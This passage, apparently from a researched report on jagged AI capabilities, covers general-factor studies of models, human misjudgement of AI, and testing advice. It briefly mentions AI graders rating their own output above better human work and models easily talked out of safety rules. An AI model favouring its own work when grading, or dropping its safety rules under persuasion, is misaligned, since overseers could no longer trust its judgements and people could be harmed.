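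ARC-AGI was unusually well suited to this because a program could both produce new puzzles and check the answers. Epoch's requirements make its staff's work measurable, but people have to apply them by hand, which is far too slow for training on millions of attempts. AI graders would be fast enough. But the models in the November test rated their own output above better human work, so a developer who used them as graders could reward the faults that Epoch's staff had marked down.

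## Why human skills correlate and what that says about AI

Training a model on one kind of puzzle doesn't necessarily improve its other skills. Among people, though, those who score well on one test usually score well on others. A pupil who is quick at number puzzles probably also knows more words than most classmates. This is partly why it seems so odd when a machine solves hard logic problems but miscounts coffee mugs.

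In 1904, the British psychologist Charles Spearman reported that people's scores on different mental tests all correlate positively. Psychologists have since found this pattern, which they call the positive manifold, in many cultures and with many sets of tests. Spearman proposed that a single quantity, *g*, lay behind the scores. Researchers now also use *g*, or the general factor, for the single statistical dimension that captures most of what a set of test scores has in common. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, reports that it usually accounts for 40 to 60% of the variance, or spread, in people's scores. General factors from different sets of tests are nearly identical, with correlations above 0.95.

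People's skills can still be quite uneven. Plenty of people have a large vocabulary and a poor sense of direction. The average correlation between two tests is about 0.45 to 0.50, and at 0.5, one score accounts for only 0.5² = 25% of the variation in the other.

### Rival explanations of the general factor

Spearman thought of *g* as "mental energy", and the psychologist Arthur Jensen later identified it with the speed or efficiency of the brain. On this view, one capacity contributes to every test, much as a car's engine affects both its acceleration and its top speed.

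Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that tests can correlate without any such capacity. Suppose the mind has 100 small, unrelated processes and each test draws on a random 50 of them. Any two tests will share about 25. If every process matters equally, the correlation between the tests is the number of shared processes divided by the number each test uses:

25 / 50 = 0.5

This is roughly what psychologists find, even though no process in the example is general. Process overlap theory, proposed in 2016, is similar but gives most weight to processes that many tests require, such as controlling attention.

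A third explanation, mutualism, is that skills help each other develop. A child who reads well picks up more words, and a larger vocabulary makes reading easier. Skills that were unrelated at first can become correlated after years of this.

All three accounts predict a positive manifold, so finding one among AI models would not show that the models have a single underlying capacity. The cause each account proposes could operate in some form in a trained model.

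| Cause | In people | In a trained model |
|---|---|---|
| One shared capacity | Speed or efficiency of the brain | Number of weights and amount of training, which help with most tasks |
| Overlapping processes | Many tests require attention and memory | Most benchmarks require reading a question, following instructions and keeping track of steps |
| Skills that help each other | Reading and vocabulary build on each other for years | Learning one skill can speed up learning another, but only while training continues |

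AI skills may also correlate for a reason with no close human equivalent. A company may work on coding, mathematics and science in the same year, with separate teams and separate data. Its models' scores in all three would then rise together even if progress in one didn't improve the others.

### Finding a general factor in models

Researchers who look for a general factor in AI treat each model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a test. Many use principal component analysis. With two benchmarks, such as logic and counting, each model can be plotted as a point on a chart, with its logic score on one axis and its counting score on the other. If the two scores rise together, the points form a long, thin cloud. The first principal component is the direction in which the cloud is longest, and its share of the variance is the fraction of the total spread that lies in that direction. The method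 works the same way with more benchmarks, each of which adds an axis. Researchers usually rescale the scores before the analysis so that every benchmark has the same spread.

If *K* tests all have the same positive correlation *r* with one another, the first component's share is:

(1 + (K − 1) × r) / K

At the human level of *r* = 0.5, this gives 55% for ten tests but 62.5% for four. A short list of benchmarks therefore gives a higher share than a long one, even if the skills are no more closely related. Factor analysis, a similar method, is meant to exclude variation that is noise or specific to one test, so it usually gives a somewhat lower share.

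*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023), the first study of this kind, analysed models from the GPT-3 period and found separate factors for reasoning, comprehension and language modelling, which here means predicting the next token. The sample was small for so many tasks, and the statistical model fitted the data poorly. The three factors correlated with one another, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.51, so they don't rule out a general factor above them. Psychologists describe human abilities in a similar way, with *g* at the top and broad abilities below it.

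In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) found a strong general factor in a much larger sample, drawn from 3,862 models on a public leaderboard after removing near-duplicates. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, far above the human figure. They had expected four groups of abilities like those in people, such as reasoning and reading, but could not fit that structure to the scores.

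Later studies agree that a general factor exists but disagree on its size. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) used ten common benchmarks in science, mathematics, coding and similar subjects. Krakauer used five, and also found that all 28 correlations among a wider set of eight were positive. The lowest estimate comes from Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, which used more varied benchmarks, including games, video and computer-aided design.

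| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 82% for three factors together |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Epoch AI | Models with at least 8 scores | Benchmarks from 2023 onwards | About 50% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

### Why the figures may be inflated

Newer models are better than older ones at almost everything. If children aged 5 to 15 took spelling and arithmetic tests, their scores would correlate strongly because the older children would do better at both, even if the two skills were barely related among children of the same age. Epoch AI warns of a similar effect in benchmark results that span several years. Krakauer corrected for this by estimating how fast each benchmark's scores rose over time and subtracting the trend. The general factor's share fell from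 90% to 77%, so improvement over time explains only part of it.

Model size has a similar effect. The models in Ilić and Gignac's sample ranged from about 100 million weights to more than 100 billion, and the number of weights correlated at 0.54 with the general factor. Human brains differ far less in size. Kearns (2025) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the dominant factor in such studies is largely a stand-in for size. When Kearns fitted a statistical model that treated size separately, the dominant factor disappeared, and the remaining abilities predicted scores on new benchmarks better than an earlier method had.

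Similarity between benchmarks also raises the share. None of Ilić and Gignac's tests covered spatial skills, and their three tests of specialist knowledge correlated with one another at 0.98 or 0.99, which makes them close to a single test. But similarity can't be the whole explanation, because benchmarks in different categories also correlate. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.79 within categories such as mathematics or coding and 0.68 between categories.

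Part of the difference from people comes from the human tests, which are shorter and noisier. Noise lowers a correlation, and dividing by the tests' reliability (how consistently they measure a test-taker) roughly undoes this. Ilić and Gignac put the reliability of human intelligence tests at about 0.75 to 0.80 in practice, and the median for their own tests at 0.97. Even with the most generous figures, people come out lower:

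People: 0.50 / 0.75 ≈ 0.67

Models: 0.73 / 0.97 ≈ 0.75

### Whether the general factor is weakening

Krakauer argues that the general factor peaked in 2023 and early 2024, when companies were all building larger versions of much the same model, and then declined as they began to specialize. The evidence is a separate analysis of four benchmarks in each of four periods.

| Period | Models | General factor's share |
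|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 64% |

The fall from 92% to 64% is large, but the last figure rests on only four models. To see how large a share could arise by chance, Krakauer shuffled the scores so that the benchmarks were unrelated. With seven models, the share reached 64% in about one shuffle in twenty, and with four it would reach that level more often. By the formula above, 64% is also about the share expected from four tests that correlate no more strongly than human tests do.

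A fall from 92% to 77% on five benchmarks has better support, because each of the two middle periods includes seven models. Krakauer attributes the fall to real differences between companies' models, but it could also have two more mundane causes. The earlier period lasted about twice as long, so general improvement had more time to inflate the correlations. The average score also rose from 59% to 80%, and as models approach full marks on a benchmark, noise makes up more of the remaining differences between them.

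Krakauer also subtracted the general factor from the scores and found that the remainders on different benchmarks had an average correlation of −0.24. He takes this as a sign that models gain some skills at the expense of others, but the method almost guarantees a correlation close to this. When five benchmarks contribute about equally to the general factor, each model's remainders must add up to roughly zero, so a high remainder on one benchmark has to be offset by low ones on others. That alone gives an average correlation of about −1 / (5 − 1) = −0.25.

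### A strong general factor with an inhuman profile

Even a perfect general factor would not mean that models have the same strengths and weaknesses as people. Suppose three models and a group of people take a logic test and a counting test.

| | Logic | Counting |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 10 |
| Model B | 70 | 40 |
| Model C | 95 | 65 |
| Average person | 60 | 95 |

The correlation between the models' logic and counting scores is exactly 1. The models average 68.3 in logic and 38.3 in counting, and each is the same distance from the average on both tests: A is 28.3 points below, B is 1.7 above and C is 26.7 above. The general factor therefore accounts for all of the variance. Yet every model scores 30 points higher in logic than in counting, while people score 35 points higher in counting.

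A correlation ignores this difference because it depends only on how far each score is from that test's average. Someone who knows that Model C is the best of the three at logic can correctly predict that it is also the best at counting. But they would be wrong to predict that it counts better than a person because it is better than a person at logic. The jaggedness index includes the human averages, so it can detect a mismatch that a factor study would miss.

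Progress does not necessarily remove the mismatch either. Model C scores 55 points higher than Model A on both the logic test and the counting test, but its own two scores are still 30 points apart.

### People and models on the same three tests

Haznitrama and colleagues found something like this with real models. Their NeuroCognition benchmark adapts three tests that psychologists use to study particular mental abilities:

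- **Raven's Progressive Matrices** shows a three-by-three grid of patterns with one missing, and the test-taker works out the rule and fills the gap. The image version uses shapes, and the text version uses strings of letters, digits and symbols.
- **Spatial Working Memory** hides a token in one of several boxes. Once the player finds it, it moves to a box that has not yet held it, until every box has had a turn. The easy version has 8 boxes and one token, and the hard version has 12 boxes and two tokens.
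- **The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test** asks the player to match cards by a hidden rule, such as colour or shape. The only feedback is whether each match is right. After five correct matches in a row, the rule changes without warning.

Ten models took the tests, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Only eleven people did the box and card tests, and only nine did the text version of Raven's matrices.

The box test gives the clearest comparison. The score is the share of tokens found, multiplied by one minus the error rate:

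(tokens found / tokens required) × (1 − errors / valid guesses)

Opening a box that the player should know is empty counts as an error, as does naming a box that doesn't exist. A player who finds every token but makes 3 errors in 30 guesses scores 1 × (1 − 3/30) = 0.9.

Models have no access to earlier turns unless the program supplies them, so Haznitrama and colleagues always gave them the full history of moves. People played once from memory and once with the history in front of them.

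| | Text, easy | Text, hard | Image, easy | Image, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, from memory | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| People, with the history | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| GPT-5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.63 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.005 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.005 |

People said their main problem was memory, and they made hardly any mistakes when they could see the history. The models always had the history, yet some still failed badly. Haznitrama and colleagues conclude that people struggle to remember, while models have trouble using information they already have.

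The image results only weakly support the second half of that conclusion. GPT-5's score on the hard image version rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the researchers added text to the picture. The text contained nothing new about the game, so GPT-5 could evidently reason about the boxes once it had the information in words. It probably had trouble reading the picture, as did the models that lose track of a line. Grok 4.1 Fast named a nonexistent box in about 100 of its 144 guesses, which also looks more like a failure to read the grid than a failure to plan.

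The hard text version is better evidence because it has no picture to misread. Five of the ten models scored between 0.54 and 0.87 on it, compared with 0.97 for people who could see the history, so these models did have trouble using a written record. Notes that restated the position at every turn had no statistically significant effect on average across eight models. But the two weakest improved by 0.23 and 0.32, so notes may help some models a lot.

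Models did best on card sorting, where people scored 0.78 from memory and 0.84 with the history. The weaker models made most of their errors after finding the right rule, when they drifted away from it or returned to one that the feedback had already ruled out.

On Raven's matrices, people and models had opposite profiles. People got 81% of the image puzzles right but only 43% of the multiple-choice text puzzles. GPT-5 got 28% of the image puzzles and 54% of the text ones. This closely resembles the invented example, with text in place of logic. But it is not a clean comparison of text with images, because the two versions use different rules. A text puzzle might depend on the number of vowels in each string, which few people would think to count. The human figure for images also comes from an earlier study with different participants.

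Haznitrama and colleagues then compared which versions of the tests were hardest for each model with which were hardest for people. The rank correlation between two people was typically 0.79. Gemini 3 Pro (0.79) and GPT-5 (0.72) matched people about as closely as people matched each other, but the other eight models had correlations near zero or below. Yet models with higher average scores on 11 standard benchmarks also tended to have higher average NeuroCognition scores, with a correlation of 0.86 across the same ten models.

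The two models with the most human-like pattern were also among the strongest, which might mean that models become less jagged as they improve. But ten models from 2025 are too few to tell. The comparison also left out the Raven results, in which GPT-5's pattern was the opposite of the human one.

### When the same score means different things

On the hard text version of the box test, people playing from memory scored 0.84 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.87. The people had forgotten which boxes they had opened, and giving them a complete list raised their score to 0.97. The model already had this list when it scored 0.87, so it could not improve in the same way.

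Psychologists check for this problem before they compare groups. A test has measurement invariance if two test-takers with the same underlying ability can expect the same score, whichever group they belong to. In a simple version, the score on a test depends on ability like this:

score = a + b × ability + noise

Here *b* is how much the score rises with ability, and *a* is the starting level. Both have to be the same for people and models if their scores are to be comparable. In the invented example, a person who scores 70 in logic would probably score about 95 in counting, whereas Model B, with the same logic score, gets 40 in counting. Better logic may go with better counting in both groups, but the starting level differs, so the same logic score doesn't indicate the same general ability.

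In *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review, Melanie Mitchell gives a reason to expect such failures. Tests for people rest on unstated assumptions, such as that the test-taker has not memorized thousands of books. A law graduate who passes the bar exam has probably also learned many skills the exam doesn't test. A model may pass mainly because its training text contained a lot of law. If so, passing is weaker evidence of how well it would handle a client.

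Training can also give a system a shortcut that no human examiner would think to rule out. Mitchell describes a neural network that classified photographs of skin lesions accurately, partly by detecting rulers. Doctors had often placed a ruler beside malignant lesions, so this shortcut worked on the test pictures but would not help in a clinic without rulers.

Researchers can test for invariance statistically, but they generally need answers to individual questions from hundreds of test-takers in each group. Eleven people and ten models are far too few. Kearns adds that it is unclear what population a sample of models represents. Companies may release only the models that did well in their own tests, and the field changes so fast that last year's models are little guide to this year's. Without evidence of invariance, a model's score on a human test shows how many questions it got right, but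 it is a poor basis for assuming that the model has the other abilities a person with that score would have.

### Whether models generalize worse than people

Mitchell argues that a person's skill at one thing often predicts their skill at similar things, but that this doesn't hold for AI. In one of her examples, researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to school word problems. In a problem about how many kiwis someone had picked over three days, they mentioned that five of the kiwis were a bit smaller than average. All the models they tested did substantially worse on problems with such additions.

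Ilya Sutskever, who helped build the 2012 image-recognition network and later co-founded OpenAI, takes a similar view. In Patel's November 2025 interview *Ilya Sutskever*, he said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared two students of competitive programming, one who practises for 10,000 hours and memorizes every technique, and another who practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career. Sutskever thinks models are like the first student but more extreme, because developers train them on every programming problem they can find. He suspects that developers also choose training tasks with the benchmarks in mind, which would explain why models do better on tests than in ordinary work.

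The general-factor studies are strong evidence against Mitchell's claim as she words it. Among models, skill at one kind of task predicts skill at others more reliably than it does among people. Epoch AI found a correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories, well above the 0.45 to 0.50 typical of human tests. Sutskever himself said that more training on text had made models better at everything "more or less uniformly".

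But the reply leaves much of the complaint unanswered. A benchmark score is an average over many questions, so two benchmarks can correlate closely even if a model solves one word problem and fails a similar one. The correlations also don't take human averages into account, as in the example of logic and counting. And a correlation across finished models can't show whether learning one skill improved the others or whether the developers trained each skill separately.

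Epoch AI calls these two possibilities the "deep" and "contingent" explanations. In the deep explanation, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so raising it improves performance on all of them. The contingent explanation is that the abilities are independent and developers improve all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either case.

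Epoch's analysis offers slight evidence for the contingent view. The next component after the general factor distinguished models that were good at multi-step computer tasks but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and this had not made its models exceptional at mathematics. However, the component was only borderline significant, and a company's priorities can shape a model's profile even if much of what the model learns carries over to other skills.

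Training experiments are better evidence, because they change one skill and measure the effect on others. In the mathematics experiment by Huan, Li and colleagues, the gains from reinforcement learning carried over to other subjects, which would not happen if the links between skills were purely contingent. The gains from imitation often did not carry over, which is hard to explain if the links are purely deep.

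Sutskever's best argument is about how fast people learn, which can't be inferred from the general factor. Evolution may have prepared people to see and move, he says, but it can't have prepared them for mathematics or programming. People still learn these subjects with far less practice than models need, which suggests that they are simply better learners. Erdil also thinks the brain has a better method of learning, but expects its advantage to be largest in the skills that evolution has worked on longest.

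Some later results make "dramatically worse" look too strong. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra learned unfamiliar games in fewer moves than the typical person who completed them. This shows that a model with enough training can learn some new tasks quickly. It does not refute Sutskever's point about how much practice models need, because GPT-6 Astra had far more training than any person has experience.

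Epoch AI suggests a further test: find a benchmark for something unusual that no developer has trained for, and see whether it correlates with the general factor. A high correlation would favour the deep explanation. However, outsiders don't know what a model saw in training, so they can't be sure which tasks are unusual for it. The answer matters because if abilities are mostly independent, developers can still build models that do almost everything, but they will have to pay for each improvement separately.

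## How people misjudge AI from the tasks they have seen

Someone who can do advanced calculus can almost certainly add, so an employer who has watched an applicant solve a hard integral does not need to ask for 17 + 25. Likewise, an applicant who gets 17 + 25 wrong is unlikely to be good at calculus. These inferences save a lot of testing because people's skills develop in a familiar order and tend to go together. People make the same inferences about AI models, although a model's strengths and weaknesses may follow a different pattern.

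### The human generalization function

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call this habit the human generalization function. It maps a question and a model's answer to a person's belief about how the model will do on another question. To measure it, they ran an online survey. Each participant first estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise the estimate. The survey collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 benchmark tasks, ranging from law to tracking players who swap positions in a football match.

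For most random pairs of questions, seeing how a model answered one changed nobody's mind about whether it could answer the other. Vafa and colleagues therefore trained BERT, a small language model, to find pairs that probably would change people's minds, and concentrated the survey on those. By BERT's estimates, people revise their beliefs more often after a wrong answer (46% of the time) than after a right one (32%). For example, people lose confidence in a model's chemistry when it gets a basic question about colour wrong, but gain little when it gets one right.

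People generalize from only some of what they see, and they go wrong mainly when two questions look related to them but are not closely related for the model. For example, Llama-2 70B correctly tracked the football players in one question but failed an almost identical one. Participants who saw the right answer became more confident that the model would get the other question right.

### How a better model can do worse

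The survey matters because people decide which questions to give a model. Vafa and colleagues imagine two models. Model A can do all arithmetic and nothing else. Model B can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, a combination no human student would have. A user who tries Model A soon learns its limits and gives it only arithmetic. A user who sees Model B solve a multivariable problem trusts it with all of mathematics.

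| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 100 of 100 right | 100 of 100 right |
| Single-variable calculus | Not used | 0 of 100 right |
| Multivariable calculus | Not used | 100 of 100 right |
| Share of answers that are right | 100% | 200 / 300 ≈ 67% |

Model B can do everything Model A can, but a third of its answers are wrong. Whether its user is worse off depends on how much harm a mistake does. If a right answer adds 1 unit of value and a wrong one subtracts *c*, Model A's total value is 100 and Model B's is 200 − 100*c*. Model B is better when *c* is below 1, as it might be in brainstorming, and worse when *c* is above 1, as it would be in medicine.

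Vafa and colleagues then scored eight real models by how well people's beliefs about each model matched its results. When right and wrong answers counted equally, GPT-4 came first with 0.569 and the much smaller Alpaca came last with 0.466. When a wrong answer counted 99 times as much as a right one, to represent a user who wants to be 99% sure, Alpaca scored higher than GPT-4, 0.392 to 0.379. They conclude that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences.

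The imaginary models show that a better model can be worse in use, but the evidence is too thin to show that GPT-4 was. The gap of 0.013 comes from 500 sampled pairs of questions, and the beliefs came from BERT, not the participants. The scoring also divides by the total weight of a model's answers. Because mistakes are weighted so heavily, the score depends almost entirely on how much people trust a model on the questions it gets wrong, and hardly at all on how many it gets wrong. The figures imply that people would have given both models a little over a 60% chance of being right on the questions the models missed. GPT-4 could therefore come last on this measure and still cause far fewer mistakes in total.

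### Projecting human difficulty onto AI

*Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) examines the reasoning behind such beliefs. It suggests that an observer gives each test-taker one level of ability and each question one level of difficulty, much as a Rasch model does. On that assumption, failing an easy question is especially strong evidence of low ability.

| Chance of a right answer | Strong student | Weak student |
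|---|---|---|
| Easy question | 99% | 80% |
| Hard question | 60% | 10% |

A student who misses the hard question still has a 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.90) ≈ 31% chance of being strong, while one who misses the easy question has only a 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.20) ≈ 5% chance. But if a model gets 80% of questions right at every level of human difficulty, missing an easy question is no worse a sign than missing a hard one.

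In August 2023, Dreyfuss and Raux tested ChatGPT 3.5 on 414 multiple-choice mathematics questions from an international test for pupils. It got 82% right, compared with 67% for adults they had recruited online. ChatGPT failed about a fifth of the questions whether they were easy or hard for humans, as measured by the share of adults who got them wrong.

They then asked other participants to predict how either ChatGPT or a randomly chosen person would do. For every 10-point increase in difficulty for humans, predictions fell by 6.5 percentage points for a person and 3.2 points for ChatGPT, so people applied about half of the human pattern to ChatGPT. They also marked ChatGPT down more after seeing it fail an easy question than after seeing it fail a hard one.

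The assumption that what is hard for people is also hard for AI is a reasonable first guess, since within a single kind of task, the items that are hard for people and for models partly overlap. It becomes a problem if people keep it despite evidence against it. To test whether they do, Dreyfuss and Raux had 117 participants make 60 decisions about whether a person or an AI should answer a question, and showed them the result each time.

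| Type of question | Person's success rate | AI's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| "Blue" (easier for people) | 78% | 66% |
| "Green" (harder for people) | 23% | 66% |

At the end, participants had to choose who would answer ten questions of each colour. The best plan is to give people the blue questions and the AI the green ones. This gets an average of 7.8 + 6.6 = 14.4 right, while using the AI for everything gets 13.2. About half of the participants dealt with an AI that had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, and 34% of them chose it for everything, compared with 15% of the others, who dealt with a plain "black box".

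Most participants in both groups, 55% and 73%, found the best plan. The habit still misled some people after 60 rounds of feedback, but it did not prevent learning. Dreyfuss and Raux also chose the experiment's rates to make overuse of the AI as likely as possible.

The same habit can drive users away from a good system. Dreyfuss and Raux showed parents some useless answers from Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice. In their example, a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, and an answer about where to install the seat is useless but less bizarre than one about baby food. After seeing bizarre answers, 39% of parents chose to receive a link to the chatbot, compared with 49% of those who had seen equally useless but more sensible ones. Only 1.3% of the first group and 3.3% of the second went on to use it, or about 6 and 15 people. Most of Dewey's answers were very useful, so the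 parents who turned away probably missed out on good advice. The experiment covered only one chatbot, so it cannot show whether bizarre answers are a bad sign in chatbots generally.

### Expecting one intelligence

People also tend to expect an AI to be about equally good at everything. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) had 203 people answer trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set of 12 questions, they estimated their own score and the score of a partner, either a person or an AI of similar accuracy. Participants who got no feedback expected an AI partner to beat them by 3.0 points and a human partner by 0.8.

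Feedback reduced the difference, but after 16 sets participants still rated the better AI partners about 0.6 points above equally accurate people. They also thought an AI's scores in the four topics were more closely related than a person's, although the real scores varied in nearly the same way. The general factor among models does not justify this belief, because it helps with choosing between two models, while the participants had to work out which topics a single model was strong or weak in.

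The tendency to see AI as human-like also affects how people predict its choices. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) asked people to predict the choices GPT-4o would make on behalf of a user, and their predictions were closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) warns that social scientists who replace volunteers with a language model may make a similar mistake when they find human-like answers on one task and expect them on related tasks too.

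All of these experiments used models from 2024 or earlier. The best models of late 2026 rarely miss the everyday questions in *Humanity's First Exam*, so a user who assumes a model good at hard mathematics can also count coffee mugs will now usually be right. The remaining mistakes may be harder to catch, because a user who has seen fifty good answers has little reason to check the next one.

### The consultant experiment

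The best-known evidence of how such misjudgements harm people's work comes from a 2023 experiment with GPT-4 involving 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. The "frontier" is the boundary between tasks that AI can and cannot do well, and it is jagged because tasks that look equally hard to people may lie on opposite sides of it.

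Each consultant first did a baseline task without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned them to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short course on writing prompts.

About half of the consultants developed a new shoe, an 18-part project that included proposing ideas, dividing up the market and writing a press release. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more parts and worked 25.1% faster, and graders rated their work about 32% higher. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of the research, gives the increase in ratings as 40%, the figure from the original 2023 working paper. According to Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), consultants in the lower half on the baseline task improved by 31% and those in the upper half by 11%.

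The other half had to say which of a company's brands had the most growth potential. The spreadsheet alone seemed to give a clear answer, but details in some interview notes pointed to a different brand.

| Group | Chose the right brand | Average time | Coherence of the report (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 38 minutes | 5.9 |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 31 minutes | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 and the short course | 60% | 26 minutes | 7.3 |

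GPT-4 handled the numbers correctly but missed the clue in the interviews, and many consultants followed its answer and chose the wrong brand. The course on prompts did not help and may have made things worse, though the difference between the two AI groups could be due to chance. Graders who did not know the right answer gave AI users higher marks for coherence, even when those users had picked the wrong brand. A manager who judged the reports by how well they were argued would have missed the errors.

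This shows that skilled people can make mistakes in their own field by following a model, even with bonuses at stake and on a task most of them could do unaided. It does not show how often this happens, because Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested only one task beyond GPT-4's abilities and revised it several times to make sure that GPT-4 would struggle with it. They also note that a newer model may be able to do any task that current models cannot.

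AI has since improved a great deal. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a review of the evidence, concludes that AI has surpassed human experts on a broad range of well-defined tasks, but that people still have an advantage in long projects, original work and calibration (knowing how likely they are to be right).

Later evidence on overreliance is less dramatic. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) analysed 122 low-confidence questions. Help that included a model's answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right and by 5.3 points when it was wrong, though the smaller gain could be due to chance. The paper treats this difference as a sign of overreliance, but any useful adviser helps more when the advice is right. Unlike the consultants, these people did not do worse when the model was wrong. The difference did not appear when people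 answered parts of a question without seeing the model's answers, so dividing up the work may be a safer way to combine people and AI.

### Models as judges of difficulty

Users who cannot tell which tasks a model will fail might ask the model. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, tested this approach with 38 models and 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems. In a separate request, each model rated the difficulty of each problem from 1 to 10 without solving it. The correlation between these ratings and accuracy was only −0.185, so the ratings accounted for about 3% of the variation in accuracy.

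Akimitsu also made a second version of each problem with an irrelevant passage, typically 37 words long, that did not change the answer.

| Model's own difficulty rating | Accuracy on the original | Accuracy with the irrelevant passage |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 to 4.0 | 66.6% | 49.0% |
| 4.2 to 6.5 | 67.7% | 53.4% |
| 6.6 to 7.5 | 59.4% | 49.1% |
| 7.6 to 9.5 | 38.1% | 32.0% |

The models could pick out the hardest problems, but they did no better on those they rated easiest than on the next group. The irrelevant passage reduced accuracy most on the problems they had rated easiest, by 17.6 points. This is partly because 42% of the model-problem pairs in the hardest group had produced no right answers without the passage, so their accuracy could not fall.

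As with the consultants' reports, a coherent explanation from a model was no sign that its answer was correct. When Akimitsu asked the models to explain their answers, the final answer followed from the written reasoning 86% of the time on the originals and 85% of the time with the passage, although far more of the answers were wrong with the passage.

The low correlation may understate how well models judge themselves, because they were asked to rate difficulty rather than their own chance of success. If a model took the question to be about students, its ratings may have matched human difficulty fairly well but predicted its own results poorly. The figure also pools strong and weak models, which may use the scale differently. A fairer test would ask each model for the probability that it will get the problem right.

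### Two opposite errors about risk

In July 2024 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined the phrase "jagged intelligence" for models that could solve complex mathematics problems but still failed very simple ones. His example, quoted in O'Toole's (2026) note on the term's history in *Phrase*, was a model that failed to identify the larger of 9.11 and 9.9. Such a failure is weak evidence about whether a model can find faults in software, so it does not show that the model is harmless. People may assume it does because a person who could not compare two decimals would hardly be a threat to a bank's computers.

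Morris and colleagues call a model's areas of unusual strength spikes. They describe two hypothetical models, one that is very persuasive but often wrong about facts, and another that is good at cyberattacks and easy to talk out of its safety rules. The two pose different risks, which neither an average score nor a list of silly mistakes would reveal.

The opposite error is to assume that a model is broadly competent because it passed an expert exam. Dreyfuss and Raux point out that ChatGPT passed a Wharton School business course but could not count the r's in "strawberry". Passing an exam is weaker evidence of other skills in a model than in a person, and examiners leave out whatever every adult can do. A company that gives a model a whole job because it passed the exam is relying on many skills that nobody has tested.

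Morris and colleagues warn that users may overestimate a model's weakest abilities because its strongest ones are so impressive. They use the term "Golem Problem" for a system that has superhuman skill in a narrow field but too little common sense to use it safely. Such a system might pursue a narrow goal without anticipating the consequences.

Weaknesses can also make a system safer, because it may need human help to carry out a complicated plan. Suppose a harmful plan has ten steps, and a model succeeds at nine of them 99% of the time and at the tenth 5% of the time. Working alone, it completes the plan in 0.99⁹ × 0.05 ≈ 4.6% of attempts. If a person or another program reliably handles the weak step, this rises to 0.99⁹ ≈ 91%. The weakness offers some protection against a system acting alone, but much less against a criminal who can supply the missing skill. The protection ends when a new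 version fixes the weakness.

Morris and colleagues add that a rising floor may make dangerous spikes more likely, because planning an attack draws on reasoning, coding and specialist knowledge together. This is plausible, but they offer no data for it. They call for research on how jaggedness relates to actual harm.

### What testers can do instead

Testers who want to know whether a system is dangerous should test the dangerous skill directly, even if the system does badly at simple puzzles. They should also give it the tools and human help that a determined attacker would have, because these may make up for its weaknesses.

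For ordinary work, testers need to check each part of the job, including parts too easy to put in a human exam. A handful of successes is not enough, because a model that fails a task 1% of the time will still get through 20 attempts without a mistake about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰). It will get through 300 only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰), so 300 successes in a row are fairly good evidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. This holds only for cases like those in the test, so testers should also vary the wording and add irrelevant details. Akimitsu argues that catching errors of this kind requires a check from outside the answer, using a verified solution, an independent solver or a changed version of the problem.

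The framework of Vafa and colleagues implies that a model should be tested on the questions people would choose to give it. For example, a company could let employees try a model for a week, ask which tasks they would now trust it with, and measure its accuracy on those tasks. A low score would show that the employees had misjudged the model, even if it did well on standard benchmarks.

Morris and colleagues recommend publishing a profile of each model's strengths and weaknesses relative to people and updating it with every version, though they concede that detailed profiles might confuse users. They also suggest tutorials that let new users see the model fail, and models that warn users about tasks they are bad at. Akimitsu's results are a reason to base such warnings on test records rather than on the model's own estimates of difficulty. A simpler measure, with some experimental support,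 is to make the system look less like a person.

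## Forecasting which work machines take over

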